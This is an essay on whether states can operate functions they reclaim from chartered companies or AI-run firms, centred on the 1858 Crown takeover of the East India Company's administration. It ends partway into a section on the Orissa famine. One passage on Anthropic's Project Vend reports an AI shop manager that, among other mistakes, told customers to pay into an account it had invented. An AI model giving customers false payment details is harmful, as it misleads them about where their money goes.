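# State capacity to operate functions reclaimed from chartered companies or AI systems

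## What a state needs in order to run a function it has taken back

States have long let companies do public work, and have sometimes reclaimed it. The largest example is British India, which the East India Company governed under a royal charter until 1858. The British Crown then took over, and governed largely with the Company's own officials, rules and files. Companies in which AI systems do most of the work raise a newer version of the problem, because a government that took over a port or a payment system from one might have nobody who knew how to keep it running.

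The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the East India Company, compared it with today's large technology firms in a *New York Times* essay on 28 August 2026. DT Next also ran the essay, as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Dalrymple concludes from the Company's fall that "states can master corporations" and that governments now lack only the political nerve. The news site Common Dreams took the essay as practical advice, under the headline *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*. It is hard to dispute that the state won, but a state that can master a company may not be able to do its work. Dalrymple mentions the transfer of the Company's functions to the "Imperial Civil Service" in a single clause, and assumes that the service knew how to perform them.

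The East India Company began in London in 1600 with a monopoly on British trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its charter also allowed it to found colonies and wage war, and between 1756 and 1803 it conquered much of the Indian subcontinent. By the end of the eighteenth century, according to Dalrymple, it collected taxes, minted coin, ran courts and a diplomatic service, and made treaties. Its army had about 200,000 men in 1803, twice as many as the British army. ThePrint puts the figure at 260,000 and reports that the soldiers swore their oath to the Company, not the Crown. An elected board, the Court of Directors, managed all this from a London office where as few as 35 people worked for much of the century. A minister who took over that office would have gained the board's papers and authority, but the people who knew how to assess the land tax in Bengal were in India.

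### Title, control and the ability to do the work

A takeover can transfer legal title, physical control and operating capacity, either together or separately. Legal title is the right to run the function, which a state gets from a statute, a court order or a contract clause. Physical control is possession of the premises, machines, bank accounts and passwords. Operating capacity consists of the people, procedures, records, equipment and judgement that keep a particular function running.

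Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows that a state can have the equipment for a service without controlling the service. After Russian strikes destroyed communications on the ground in 2022, Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink for drones, artillery correction and contact with the front. Their terminals were no help near Russian-occupied Crimea, where Musk declined to enable coverage. Dalrymple notes that the refusal reportedly frustrated a naval drone operation. Ukraine had never owned the network, so it was not reclaiming a function, but a state that seized a service's equipment and left control of the network with the former operator would be in much the same position.

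Most of the instruments that governments use against powerful companies do nothing to build operating capacity. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways for states to restrain or stop AI companies: antitrust suits, fines, export controls, compulsory audits, and cutting a company off from electricity, cloud services or computing power. Only one measure it lists, recruiting developers to build the government's own AI systems, would leave a ministry with some ability to operate after the company had gone.

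China, the other country Dalrymple offers as proof that states can win, fits the same pattern. Its regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market flotation, forced the firm to restructure and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion, all without having to run a payment app themselves. In satellite internet, where Beijing did want an operator under its own direction, a state enterprise that reports directly to it runs a separate network, Guowang. Both approaches avoid the difficulty of taking over a running operation, and a government with time to spare may well prefer them, but one that needs the service immediately has to take over the existing operation as it is.

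### State capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. One way to measure it is by results, as the political scientist Robert Rotberg, whom Singh and Reuel cite, does when he ranks states by how effectively they deliver the most crucial public goods, which can range from security to health care and education. This measure is misleading when an outside organization runs the function. A country whose water comes from a well-run company scores highly on delivery even if nobody in its ministries could run the water system.

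The sociologist Michael Mann offers a more useful definition in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which separates two meanings of "state power". Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society. His example is a queen who shouts "off with his head" and gets her wish, provided the person is at hand. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". For example, a modern state can assess and collect income tax at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

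The two vary independently, so Mann gets four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome, Persia, Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came near it |

A government uses despotic power to seize a function by decree but needs infrastructural power to run it afterwards, and it can have plenty of the first and little of the second. In Mann's feudal category, medieval kings governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clergy and towns agreed to provide but controlled themselves. A modern democracy fits his bureaucratic category for most purposes, but when it buys a vital service from the only company that understands it, its position for that service is closer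 to the medieval king's.

General state capacity is different from operating capacity, which is the ability to run a particular function. For example, a government that can tax tens of millions of people may still be unable to run a harbour.

Mann also lists techniques by which states extended their reach: a centrally coordinated division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. He argues that none of them is specific to the state and that they develop in society at large. This somewhat helps a government that wants to reclaim a function, since methods a company developed, such as its bookkeeping, can serve a ministry equally well, but only if they exist in a form that others can adopt.

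### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Much of what a workforce knows does not exist in such a form. The term for this, tacit knowledge, goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first examples are riding a bicycle and swimming, which people can do without being able to explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat.

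Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they serve. He calls the first kind of awareness subsidiary and the second focal. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, and when we fix our attention wholly on one particular, Polanyi argues, "we destroy its meaning". If he is right, a manual can list the particulars but cannot convey the skill of relying on them together. The article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* extends the point to the hunches and informed guesses people use to explore a problem, which are roughly what an operator relies on when a dial gives an odd reading.

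In discussions of organisations, "tacit knowledge" usually means know-how that people have gained through practice and have not written down. This is looser than Polanyi's sense, which covers only knowledge that can't be fully put into words. Some of the know-how could be written down but never was, such as a clerk's knowledge of which district always sends its returns late. A government can collect this kind by interviewing people, perhaps in weeks. Newcomers acquire Polanyi's kind by working beside someone who has it and then practising. For both kinds, the government needs the experts to be present and reasonably willing to help for a while before or after the takeover.

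Polanyi argued from examples rather than measurements, and he gives no way to tell how much of the work in a tax office or a chemical plant depends on skills that, like riding a bicycle, can't be fully learned from written instructions. The share must vary a great deal between functions, so a government planning a takeover would have to find it out for each one. The easiest way is to have outsiders attempt the work from the documents alone while the experts are still there to watch.

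### The five parts of operating capacity

The following list gives the parts to look for in any takeover, with the sign by which a gap tends to become visible.

| Part | What it covers | How a gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who can do the work now, in sufficient numbers, and who will stay | The posts exist on paper and nobody can cover the night shift |
| Procedures | Rules, manuals and routines, including the software that applies them | New staff do the steps in the wrong order, or wait for instructions |
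| Records | Accounts, maps, case files, designs, logs | Nobody can tell who has paid, or where the pipe runs |
| Equipment and supplies | Buildings, machines, spare parts, fuel, licences; for an AI system, also computing power and the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model | Work stops when the stock runs out or a supplier refuses to deliver |
| Judgement | The ability to set priorities, notice that something has gone wrong and put it right | The service looks normal until the first unusual day |

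Strength in one part of this capacity does not make up for the absence of another. A waterworks with excellent engineers and no chlorine cannot supply safe water. A function can survive longer without some parts than others. A control room may need a competent person within the hour, while a missing map of the pipes might do no harm until a main bursts months later. Money also helps more with some parts than others. The state can buy pumps quickly if someone is selling them, and it can hire engineers, but it can get one with ten years' experience of this particular network only if a former engineer agrees to come back.

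Clear procedures and good records can partly substitute for experience, because they let less experienced staff do more with less guesswork. A state may also accept a poorer service for a time. Manual fallback, which means running a function by hand while the automated system is off, will usually be slower and handle less. That may be tolerable for parking permits but dangerous for an electricity grid. Any assessment of whether a state can run a function therefore needs to specify the level of service and how long the state must sustain it.

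Judgement is the part that governments are most likely to think they already have. It includes both directing the work and correcting it. Ministers can direct the work, for example by deciding that hospitals get power before factories. Mann remarks that a bureaucracy has a high capacity for organisation but cannot set its own goals, so direction properly comes from outside the organisation. Correcting the work means recognising that a reading is false or that a rule is producing absurd results in one district, which usually takes someone who has done the job. A new owner may be able to direct the work on the day of the takeover but remain unable to correct it for months.

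### When the operator is an AI system

An AI-run entity is a company or other organisation in which AI systems, rather than people, make the day-to-day decisions and do the work. The first and last rows of the table may therefore include almost no people. The model supplies the labour and most of the judgement, and part of the procedure is encoded in its weights, which officials cannot read like a manual. Documents from the developer would not necessarily fill the gap. Singh and Reuel point out that OpenAI declined to disclose the architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method of its model GPT-4. A court could perhaps order a company to hand over such details, but while they would help an engineer understand how the model was made, they would not teach anyone how to run a port.

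The people outside the entity matter as much. If the entity has done the work for long enough, the people who used to do it will have retired or moved on, and those who remain will have had no practice. This loss of skill through disuse, in a person or a whole profession, is called deskilling. In 1858 the Crown could keep the East India Company's officials, but a state taking a function back from an AI-run entity might find no equivalent group.

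Actual businesses managed by AI have been much more modest. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs physically restocked the shop.

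The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the model for the job. Developers have since released far more capable models, so these mistakes are poor evidence of what an AI manager could do now. The shop is more useful as an example of how easily people can take back a small operation. Anyone in the office could have taken it over in an afternoon with a price list and a key to the refrigerator, because the work required only common skills.

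A reclaimed function is hard to run when many people depend on it and the skills it requires have become rare. The evidence on such cases is indirect, and comes from takeovers in which the operators were human, industries that lost their specialists, and organisations that had to work without an automated system they were used to. Of the takeovers, the East India Company's is the most fully documented, and most of its operators stayed.

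## How the Crown took over the East India Company's administration in 1858

Parliament took India from the East India Company in 1858, after a revolt the previous year that began among the Company's Indian soldiers. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1915) says the revolt ended "double government", the system in which the Company and a government board divided power and responsibility between them. British ministers had by then supervised the Company's government in India for 74 years. The Company had lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833. After that it was in effect a contractor for governing India, holding its territories in trust for the Crown until Parliament decided otherwise.

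The first section of the UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, passed on 2 August 1858, transferred the Company's territories and powers to the Queen. The Act has 75 sections, many of which deal with keeping the administration running during the change. Seton (1926), in *The India Office*, judges that the machinery of government in India was "at the time, unchanged". Seton was a senior official of the department that inherited the work and set out to trace its continuity with the Company, so he had some reason to find continuity, but the text of the Act largely supports his judgment.

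### What the state had learned before 1858

Parliament created the Board of Control in 1784 to supervise the Company's rule. The Board was formally a committee of ministers, but its president soon exercised nearly all its powers. Martin Moir, a former archivist of the India Office records, describes the routine in his introduction to Mill's *Writings on India* (1990). The governments in India wrote to the Company's headquarters in Leadenhall Street, and the Company had to give the Board copies of the letters. The Company's staff then drafted a reply, known as a despatch, which the Board could approve or alter before it went out. On war, peace and diplomacy, the Board could write its own orders and have a small secret committee of directors forward them.

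Successive ministers had therefore seen the important papers and made the final decisions on them. The Board had also divided Indian business by subject into branches such as revenue, military and political affairs. Seton traces five of the later India Office's six correspondence departments to that scheme.

But checking drafts is easier than writing them. The Board started with a staff of eleven, including two messengers and an office-keeper. Most of the skilled drafters worked in the Company's office, under an official called the Examiner of Indian Correspondence. According to Moir's introduction to Mill, the Examiner wrote almost all the despatches himself until 1804, and even later he had only two or three assistants and about a dozen clerks. Promoting clerks by seniority did not reliably produce people who could draft, so the directors began to hire outsiders, among them the historian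 James Mill in 1819. His son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, joined in 1823 at the age of 17. He picked up the tacit knowledge of the job by writing despatches that his superiors revised, and within a few years he was running the correspondence with the Indian princely states.

Lord Stanley, the last president of the Board and the first Secretary of State for India, later had to fit the two staffs into one set of grades. He found this very difficult because the Company's officials "were so superior to those of the Board". Seton took the remark second-hand from another minister's memoirs, but one would expect such a difference, since the Company's officials wrote the despatches and the Board's checked them.

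London also ran less of the administration than its paperwork might suggest. Engineers laid telegraph cables across the Gulf to India only in the 1860s, according to Qatar Digital Library's *The India Office*. In 1858, therefore, ministers mostly set policy and reviewed decisions that officials in India had taken weeks or months earlier. To do that sensibly, they needed enough knowledge in London and needed the officials in India to stay.

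The state had already taken over the supply of new senior officials. These officials belonged to the covenanted civil service, whose members signed a covenant, or formal agreement, with the Company. For decades the Company's directors had nominated them, and nearly all of them passed through its college at Haileybury. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* describes a great shortage of covenanted men under this arrangement in the 1820s, which led to a temporary second route into the service through a board of examiners in London.

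An Act of 1853 took the nominations away from the Company's directors. A committee under the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay drew up rules for open competition in 1854. A further Act ended admissions to Haileybury in January 1856 and closed the college on 31 January 1858. Ilbert shows that the new law of August 1858 kept the principle of open examination. Officials recruited this way had at most a few years' experience by then, so they can have added little to the government's ability to run India that autumn. But the Crown already had a way to replace the Company's officials as they retired.

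### Mill's objection

The Company fought its abolition, and John Stuart Mill, by then its Examiner, drafted its petition to Parliament. The House of Commons received it on 9 February 1858 and the House of Lords two days later, according to The Victorian Web. Hansard records that the petition asked the Commons not to approve any change in the government of India during "the present unhappy disturbances". The revolt was still going on, and a failed handover could have done great harm.

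Mill's main argument, part of which Seton quotes, was that the government already had the deciding voice in Indian affairs through the Board, and so was accountable for whatever had gone wrong. Abolishing the Company would give ministers no new power and would deprive them of the Court of Directors. Mill argued that anyone who expected this to improve government had to believe that ministers had governed badly because they had "experienced and responsible advisers".

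The argument is strong against a minister governing alone, but weaker if the government can abolish the Company and keep the advisers. Mill anticipated this reply, and the petition set conditions for any new council. The council had to be large enough to combine financial, judicial, diplomatic and military experience, because no small group knew the whole of India, and the officials had to work for it. Otherwise the minister would settle everything important with his subordinates and the council would hear about it afterwards. Supporters of the change could also reply that advisers with a separate constitutional position cause delay and blur responsibility, however much they know.

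That spring, Lord Ellenborough, then president of the Board, sent a despatch censuring the Governor-General, Lord Canning, for a proclamation about the province of Oudh, and the outcry forced Ellenborough to resign. He had been Governor-General himself, so his trouble did not come from a lack of Indian experience. Mill used the episode as an example in a pamphlet that The Victorian Web quotes. He wrote that Ellenborough had been without a council, "or rather, he passed over his Council", and that every minister for India would be in that position under the constitutions then proposed.

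Hardly anyone in Parliament wanted a minister to run India without expert advice, but the parties disagreed about who should choose the experts. The first bill, from Lord Palmerston's government, proposed a council of eight, all nominated by the Crown. The next government proposed a council of eighteen, with some members elected by voters in five cities, including Manchester and Belfast. According to Ilbert, this plan had no defenders when the House met again after Easter.

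### The Council of India

Parliament settled on a Council of India with fifteen members, sitting in London. Under sections 7 to 10 of the Act, the Company's directors elected seven from among present and former directors, and the Crown appointed eight. At least four of the seven and five of the eight had to have served or lived in India for at least ten years, and the rules for filling later vacancies preserved this minimum of nine. Members with this experience also had to have left India within the previous ten years, though Parliament exempted directors and the Company's London officers from that limit.

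The directors had fourteen days after the Act passed to make their choice. If they refused or failed to act, the Crown could appoint seven of them. The UK Parliament thus made the outgoing management's cooperation useful but not essential, at least at the top.

By Seton's count, eleven of the first fifteen councillors had been directors, so the Crown must have appointed some of them itself. Stanley resisted pressure from Benjamin Disraeli, the government's leader in the Commons, to give seats to deserving members of their party. Councillors could not sit in Parliament. They held office during good behaviour, which in practice meant for life, so a minister could not easily remove one who gave him unwelcome advice.

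The Secretary of State presided over the Council and could overrule it on most questions. Orders for India normally had to lie in the Council's room for seven days so that members could read them and record their opinions. If a majority objected in writing, the minister had to record his reasons for going ahead. He could send urgent orders at once, giving his reasons, and could send secret orders on matters such as war and diplomacy without telling the Council, a power he had inherited from the Board of Control. The Council did have a veto on spending, because nobody could grant or appropriate Indian revenue without a majority vote at one of its meetings.

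Mill therefore got most of the knowledge he had asked for but only part of the independence. A minister in Ellenborough's position could probably still have sent a similar despatch alone by treating it as secret or urgent. An article dated from Leadenhall Street on 31 August 1858, the eve of the takeover, and reproduced by The Victorian Web, reached a similar view. Its writer had confidence in all the councillors and thought they knew enough to govern India successfully, but also thought the Council might break down, in which case "the fault will lie in the system, not in the men".

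The Council members' knowledge also went out of date. Someone who had left Bengal in 1850 knew the province as it was before the revolt. In 1907 Parliament shortened the permitted absence from India to five years, and Seton notes that this made the Council's experience more current. A state that retains its predecessor's experts as advisers has to keep finding newer ones. Britain could do this because it continued to send officials to India.

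### How the Act kept the work going

Throughout the continuity clauses, Parliament let existing posts, rules and obligations carry on and put the Crown or its minister in the Company's place. Officials could change these arrangements later, but they did not have to redesign any of them before opening the office.

Under section 15 of the Act, the London staffs of the Company and the Board became the staff of the Secretary of State on the day the Act took effect. He could reduce their numbers afterwards, and he had six months to propose a permanent organisation. Keeping everyone at first was probably wasteful for a time, but it meant he did not have to guess in the first week which people he could do without. According to Seton, the new India Office had seventeen departments in 1859, and it merged them gradually as senior Company men retired.

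Section 18 treated an official's move to the new office as "a Continuance of his previous Appointment or Employment". His years with the Company still counted towards his pension, so he lost no pension rights by staying. Arthur Guillum Scott joined the Company's London office at 15 and retired from the India Office at 65, in the twentieth century, on the full-pay pension that the Company had allowed after fifty years' service. Mill retired instead, so the new department lost the head of its drafting office, but it kept the assistants and clerks who had worked under him.

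Under section 58, everyone who held an office, employment or commission under the Company in India kept it, along with any pension claims, but now held it under the Queen as if the Crown had appointed them. Section 56 transferred the Company's forces to the Crown on their existing pay and terms, although many of the European soldiers refused to accept that Parliament could transfer them.

Under section 30, the authorities that already made appointments and promotions in India continued to do so, subject to the same qualifications. The Crown took over the choice of the Governor-General and the governors of Madras and Bombay, but a district office that needed a clerk could hire one as before. If every vacancy had gone to London, the new department would have had to understand thousands of local posts at once, and the letters alone would have taken months.

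Section 59 of the Government of India Act 1858 kept the existing orders and regulations of the Court of Directors and the Board in force until someone changed them. Section 64 did the same for Acts of Parliament and other legal provisions about India. It also required references to the Company or its directors to be read as references to the "Secretary of State in Council", so magistrates could go on using the same law books.

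In Section 51, Parliament required the new office to follow the Company's practice for issuing payment warrants until the Queen in Council altered it. Three members of the Council would sign the warrants in place of the two directors who had signed them before. Without this provision, the cashier in London might have had no valid signature on which to pay a supplier or a pensioner.

Section 62 transferred all the Company's books, records and archives to the Secretary of State, except those concerning its shares and dividends. The Company still needed these because it survived as a shell that paid its shareholders until it was wound up in 1874. The Secretary of State also took on many of the people who had written the earlier correspondence. They could explain what an old despatch meant, or at least say where to look for the reply.

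Under section 67 of the Government of India Act 1858, the Company's treaties bound the Queen, and its contracts remained enforceable by and against the Secretary of State in Council. Section 66 let him take the Company's place in pending lawsuits without changing the name on the papers. Indian princes who had treaties with the Company and merchants who had agreed to supply the army did not have to negotiate again. The government was facing a revolt, and keeping the loyalty of allies and suppliers may have mattered as much as keeping the clerks.

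### The interval before the proclamation

The Act took effect at the beginning of September 1858, thirty days after it passed. The Queen's proclamation announced the change in India on 1 November. For about two months, officials there were still governing in the Company's name, although it no longer had the legal power to govern.

Section 75 required the authorities to proclaim the Act in each part of British India as soon as they conveniently could after the Governor-General received it. Until they did, anything done there in the Company's name was as valid as if Parliament had never passed the Act. For example, a tax receipt issued in Madras in October was still valid, and a judge's order still bound the parties. Meanwhile, the new minister in London could start work with his Council and staff without waiting for the news to reach India.

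In 1858, acts done in the Company's name remained valid for a while after its power had ended. Any takeover directed from one place and carried out in another needs a similar provision, so that officials know whose orders to follow and the public knows that a payment or permit will stand. Most officials also kept the same superior, because Canning, whom the Company's directors had appointed with the Crown's approval, remained Governor-General throughout.

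### The covenanted few and the Indian staff

The covenanted service was small. The Bombay government counted 161 covenanted civilians in September 1870, according to the India Office's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*. Bombay was one of the three old presidencies, the main divisions of British territory in India. The count suggests that the service had hundreds of members, or at most a thousand or so, across British India, but it is only a rough guide because it covers one presidency and dates from twelve years after the takeover.

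Covenanted civil servants held the senior posts and supervised the districts. A much larger uncovenanted staff, many of them Indians, did most of the daily work. They copied letters, kept land and tax registers, translated and served in the lower courts. They also had local knowledge that a British official on a short posting might lack. Their numbers are much harder to establish than those of the covenanted service.

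People outside the covenanted service held even many of the higher posts. A law of 1793 had reserved most civil offices for covenanted men, but there was so much work that the authorities appointed others to many of them. According to Ilbert, Parliament validated these irregular appointments in 1861 and limited the reservation to a list of posts. A minister in 1858 who decided whom he needed by looking only at covenanted men would have missed many of the people already running the administration.

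The broad wording of section 58 avoided that mistake. It named no grades and required no list of essential workers, so it covered a record-keeper in a district office as well as a judge. A government taking over an unfamiliar operation seldom knows at the start which junior employee is the only one who understands the accounts. A general rule that everyone stays keeps it from losing that person by mistake, though it also means paying some people the government later finds it does not need.

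By keeping the Company's staff and methods of appointment, the Crown also kept an administration that depended on Indians' work but gave them little authority. An 1833 law had declared that no Indian should be barred from office because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but Seton concedes that it took a long time to produce results.

### The five parts of operating capacity in 1858

The Crown obtained all the capacity it needed to run the administration, but had built only some of it. The table shows which parts the British state already had and which it received through the Act.

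| Part | In the state's hands before the Act | From the Company in 1858 |
|---|---|---|
| People | The Board's ministers and clerks; open examination for new senior officials | The London staff; covenanted and uncovenanted officials in India; former directors |
| Procedures | The routine for reviewing despatches | Regulations, payment practice and the working methods of each office |
| Records | The Board's copies of letters and proceedings | The Company's own books and archives |
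| Equipment and supplies | The Crown's own troops and ships | Land, buildings, stores, cash and the Company's forces |
| Judgement | Ministers' experience of setting policy | Experience of applying it in India and of noticing errors |

The Board of Control's experience of supervising the Company made the takeover safer, though it would not have been enough to govern India. Stanley and his officials knew how the Company worked, whom to keep and which decisions ministers had always made. A government without such a supervisor would have had to learn those things while running the administration.

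The case is therefore strong evidence that a state can reclaim a very large function without interrupting it if nearly all the operators stay. We can learn little from it about whether Britain could have governed India without them. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because Parliament could offer officials the same work, pay and pension, and few of them had another employer who wanted their knowledge of Indian administration.

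The Act gives the least assurance about officials' judgement. It put people with Indian experience on the Council and left others in the districts, but it could not ensure that they would notice trouble in time or that their superiors would listen. In 1866 the government failed badly in the Orissa famine.

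## What the Crown could not take over by statute in India

The takeover of 1858 worked in the basic sense that courts sat and revenue came in throughout the first years of Crown rule. Within eight years, however, nearly half of the Company's old European force had taken their discharge, the government in London had sent an outsider to put the finances in order, and about a million people had died in a famine that officials recognised too late. The Crown had acquired an administration that could keep running, but directing and correcting it required things that Parliament could not transfer by statute.

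### The soldiers who refused to be transferred

The Company had its own European infantry and artillery in India, alongside a much larger Indian army and the Queen's regiments stationed there. The UK Parliament transferred the Company's forces to the Queen on their existing terms, including the limits on where they had to serve. Algernon West, in *Sir Charles Wood's Administration of Indian Affairs, From 1859 to 1866*, calls the transfer purely nominal. He argues that the Company had governed India as trustee for the Crown, so its soldiers now served the Crown directly.

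The soldiers thought the transfer amounted to a new enlistment, so the Queen should either enlist them again and pay a fresh bounty, the sum a man received on joining, or let them go. According to Lord Roberts's *Forty-One Years in India*, the government answered that the end of the Company had not altered the conditions of service. Sir Charles Wood, who became Secretary of State for India in June 1859, called the claim "totally unfounded" the following month. Hansard records him adding that the men had forgotten their oath, and that one of them, when shown it, admitted he had no reason to complain.

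The government had a good case on the wording of section 56, because Parliament had changed the soldiers' employer and left their terms alone. But Canning had confused the matter in November 1858 by congratulating four European cavalry regiments on becoming "an integral part of the Royal forces". Brereton's *The White Mutiny* points out that a royal commission was still debating the terms at the time. Peter Stanley's *White Mutiny* traces the protest to the force's own culture and to popular ideas about rights that the men had brought from Britain. West suspected that they simply wanted a bounty, a discharge or a trip to England. Whichever explanation is right, the government's legal case did not make unwilling soldiers more useful.

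The government gave way and offered discharges. Wood told the Commons in June 1860, according to Hansard, that about 11,000 men had taken them, leaving about 12,000 in a force that had numbered more than 24,000. Roberts remembered 10,000 going home out of 16,000. The two accounts roughly agree on how many left, and their totals may differ partly because some new regiments had hardly formed. The encyclopedia article *White mutiny* puts the number who left at 10,116, of whom 2,809 joined the British army after returning home. One member of Parliament later complained, according to Hansard, that recruiting officers were waiting for the men when they landed.

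The state paid for the men's passage home and then sent out replacements. It could manage without the men who left because, by Wood's figures, it had about 90,000 of the Queen's troops in India during the revolt. A government whose only trained operators had left would have had no such reserve.

The departures also helped to settle what kind of army the Crown would keep. According to Hansard, Wood was still defending a separate European force for India in August 1859, arguing that it would supply educated men who expected to spend their lives there and would study the languages. Letters from Lord Clyde and Sir William Mansfield, two senior generals in India, helped to change his mind. Wood had first understood that recent recruits were to blame for the protest, but the generals reported that veterans of the Bengal Artillery had joined or led it and that nobody had warned the officers. Clyde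 thought that the memory of "this strike or mutiny" would never die out in a force that stayed permanently in India. So many men had left that a local army of the size its supporters wanted would also have required raising at least 40,000 men.

Canning and the Council of India opposed abolition, the Council unanimously. Lord Stanley, by then out of office, put their case in the Commons. According to Hansard, he read out Canning's objection that frontier work and the management of Indian regiments depended on officers who had trained for India and stayed there, whereas officers of the general army could leave whenever they liked. Wood had made much the same argument about tacit knowledge a year earlier, but he now put discipline and political safety first and proposed to get the specialists another way. Parliament agreed by large majorities in 1860.

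The remaining soldiers could choose between discharge and the Queen's army. According to Hansard, Wood said in August 1860 that those who transferred received credit for two years' service, and West also mentions a small bounty. The government thus offered the choice, and some of the money, that it had refused the year before. Fourteen brigades of artillery, three regiments of cavalry and nine of infantry joined the regular army. Wood quoted an estimate that converting the whole local force to Queen's troops would add about £114,000 a year, a small sum compared with total expenditure of at least £14 million.

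The reform of the Indian regiments was harder. The government reduced the number of European officers in each, following the "irregular" regiments, which had managed with three each when an ordinary infantry regiment had 26 on its books. From January 1861 the surplus officers could join a new Staff Corps, a single list from which the government filled posts in the regiments and in work such as surveying and telegraphs. More than 1,300 joined. Other officers complained that members of the corps were overtaking them in rank. Parliament had guaranteed the officers unchanged terms to keep the army steady during the handover, and in 1863 a commission found that the government had infringed this guarantee on three points. The guarantee thus restricted what ministers could do with the army. In June 1870 the writer George Chesney thought that the army's reconstruction had "still to be entered upon".

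### Bringing in a finance minister

The revolt had also left the Indian government spending far more than it collected. Expenditure rose from £33.9 million in 1856–57 to £50.5 million in 1859–60. The Company's government had covered earlier deficits by keeping its treasury open to anyone who would lend on the advertised terms. West thought this a poor way to encourage economy. The Company's government had never had a proper budget either. *India Under Lord Dalhousie* describes a budget and scientific accounts as the one administrative reform that Dalhousie, Canning's predecessor, appeared to have left undone. The revolt then disorganised the accounts that did exist. Hansard shows that in August 1860 Wood had to admit to the Commons that he had misjudged the deficits of the previous two years.

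Benjamin Disraeli remarked that India, for all its generals and administrators, "seems never to have produced a chancellor of the exchequer". In 1859 Wood, a former Chancellor himself, sent James Wilson to India. Wilson had started as a shopkeeper's apprentice in Scotland, edited the *Economist* for many years, and held office at the Treasury and the Board of Control. He took a seat on the Governor-General's council that had previously gone to a barrister. Wood gave him clear instructions on policy but left the timing and method to the government in India.

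Wilson presented his first financial statement in Calcutta on 18 February 1860. Even after cuts, he expected a deficit of £6.5 million in the coming year. He introduced an annual budget that required every department to submit estimates for approval before the year began, so that the government could prevent unauthorised spending. Madras and Bombay got more freedom within the limits set for them. He halved most import duties, which the government had raised during the revolt, and merchants in Calcutta helped to revalue the goods. The new income tax was 4 per cent on incomes of £50 a year or more and 2 per cent on those between £20 and £50, with smaller incomes exempt.

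Wilson's other project was paper money. Almost all payments in India were in silver rupees, so the government had to keep large stocks of coin across the country and use soldiers to escort it between treasuries. Three banks issued a few notes, but these hardly circulated outside the main cities. Wilson planned government notes backed one-third by coin or bullion and two-thirds by government securities. Wood wanted the stricter English rule, which let the government issue a fixed amount against securities but required coin or bullion for every note beyond it. Wood's view prevailed after Wilson's death, and the government was allowed to issue up to £4 million against securities. Circulation had passed £10 million by October 1866, although few people outside the main cities used the notes for local payments.

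West's figures show how quickly the deficit closed:

| Year | Income (£ million) | Expenditure (£ million) | Balance (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858–59 | 36.1 | 50.2 | −14.2 |
| 1859–60 | 39.7 | 50.5 | −10.8 |
| 1860–61 | 42.9 | 46.9 | −4.0 |
| 1861–62 | 43.8 | 43.9 | −0.1 |
| 1862–63 | 45.1 | 43.3 | +1.8 |

West had been Wood's private secretary and wrote partly to praise him, but by West's own figures London does not deserve all the credit. Almost all the savings came from the army. A commission of officers from the inherited service had started looking for savings there in July 1859, before Wilson reached India, and had recommended an annual military budget. The surplus of 1862–63 came mainly from an exceptional year for opium revenue. Wilson contributed taxes and a method for deciding what the government could afford. He still needed officers who knew where the army wasted money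 and district officials who could collect an unfamiliar tax without provoking another revolt.

He also needed backing. When Sir Charles Trevelyan, the Governor of Madras, published his objection to the income tax, Wood recalled him at once, although Trevelyan was a friend and former colleague. The presidencies might well have ignored a specialist who lacked that support.

Wilson fell ill in August 1860 and died within days. Samuel Laing replaced him and went home sick in 1862. Trevelyan, whom Wood had forgiven, came next, and his health failed in 1865. The accounts took longest to fix. Wood told the Commons that year that they had rested on "most erroneous principles". According to his speech, recorded in Hansard's *India East India Revenue Accounts*, Wilson had done something to improve them and Laing more, but Trevelyan was the first to tackle them in earnest. Two accountants came from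 England to finish the job because the government thought nobody in India had the necessary training.

The income tax lapsed in August 1865. *Sir Charles Wood's Indian Policy, 1853-1866* (Moore, 1964) concludes that Wood never found a new source of revenue that could grow with the country's needs, and that he held back irrigation works as a result. An outside expert had repaired the budget within two years, but it took a succession of outside experts to keep it in order.

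### A routine that went round the minister

Wood found a different problem in his own office, where he was worse placed to direct policy than the president of the Board of Control had been under the Company, although Parliament had meant to strengthen the minister. The president had seen important despatches twice, first as informal drafts, before the directors had committed themselves, and again for final approval. The informal stage ended with the Board in 1858. According to West, the office's secretaries then sent their drafts straight to a committee of the Council of India, and the Secretary of State saw a despatch only after the committee's members had approved it.

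Nobody had designed this. The staff had simply kept doing the parts of the old routine that still had people to perform them. Wood changed the order so that drafts came to him before the committee. He could see the fault because he had been president of the Board four years earlier and remembered how the routine had worked. A minister new to the subject might have taken a steady supply of finished despatches to mean the office was working well.

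### The Orissa famine

Orissa, on the coast south-west of Calcutta, was part of Bengal. About three million people lived in its three British districts. The rains of 1865 stopped early and most of the main rice crop failed. Forest and bad roads cut the districts off by land, and the monsoon made their harbours almost unusable from about June 1866, so the government had until then to bring in food.

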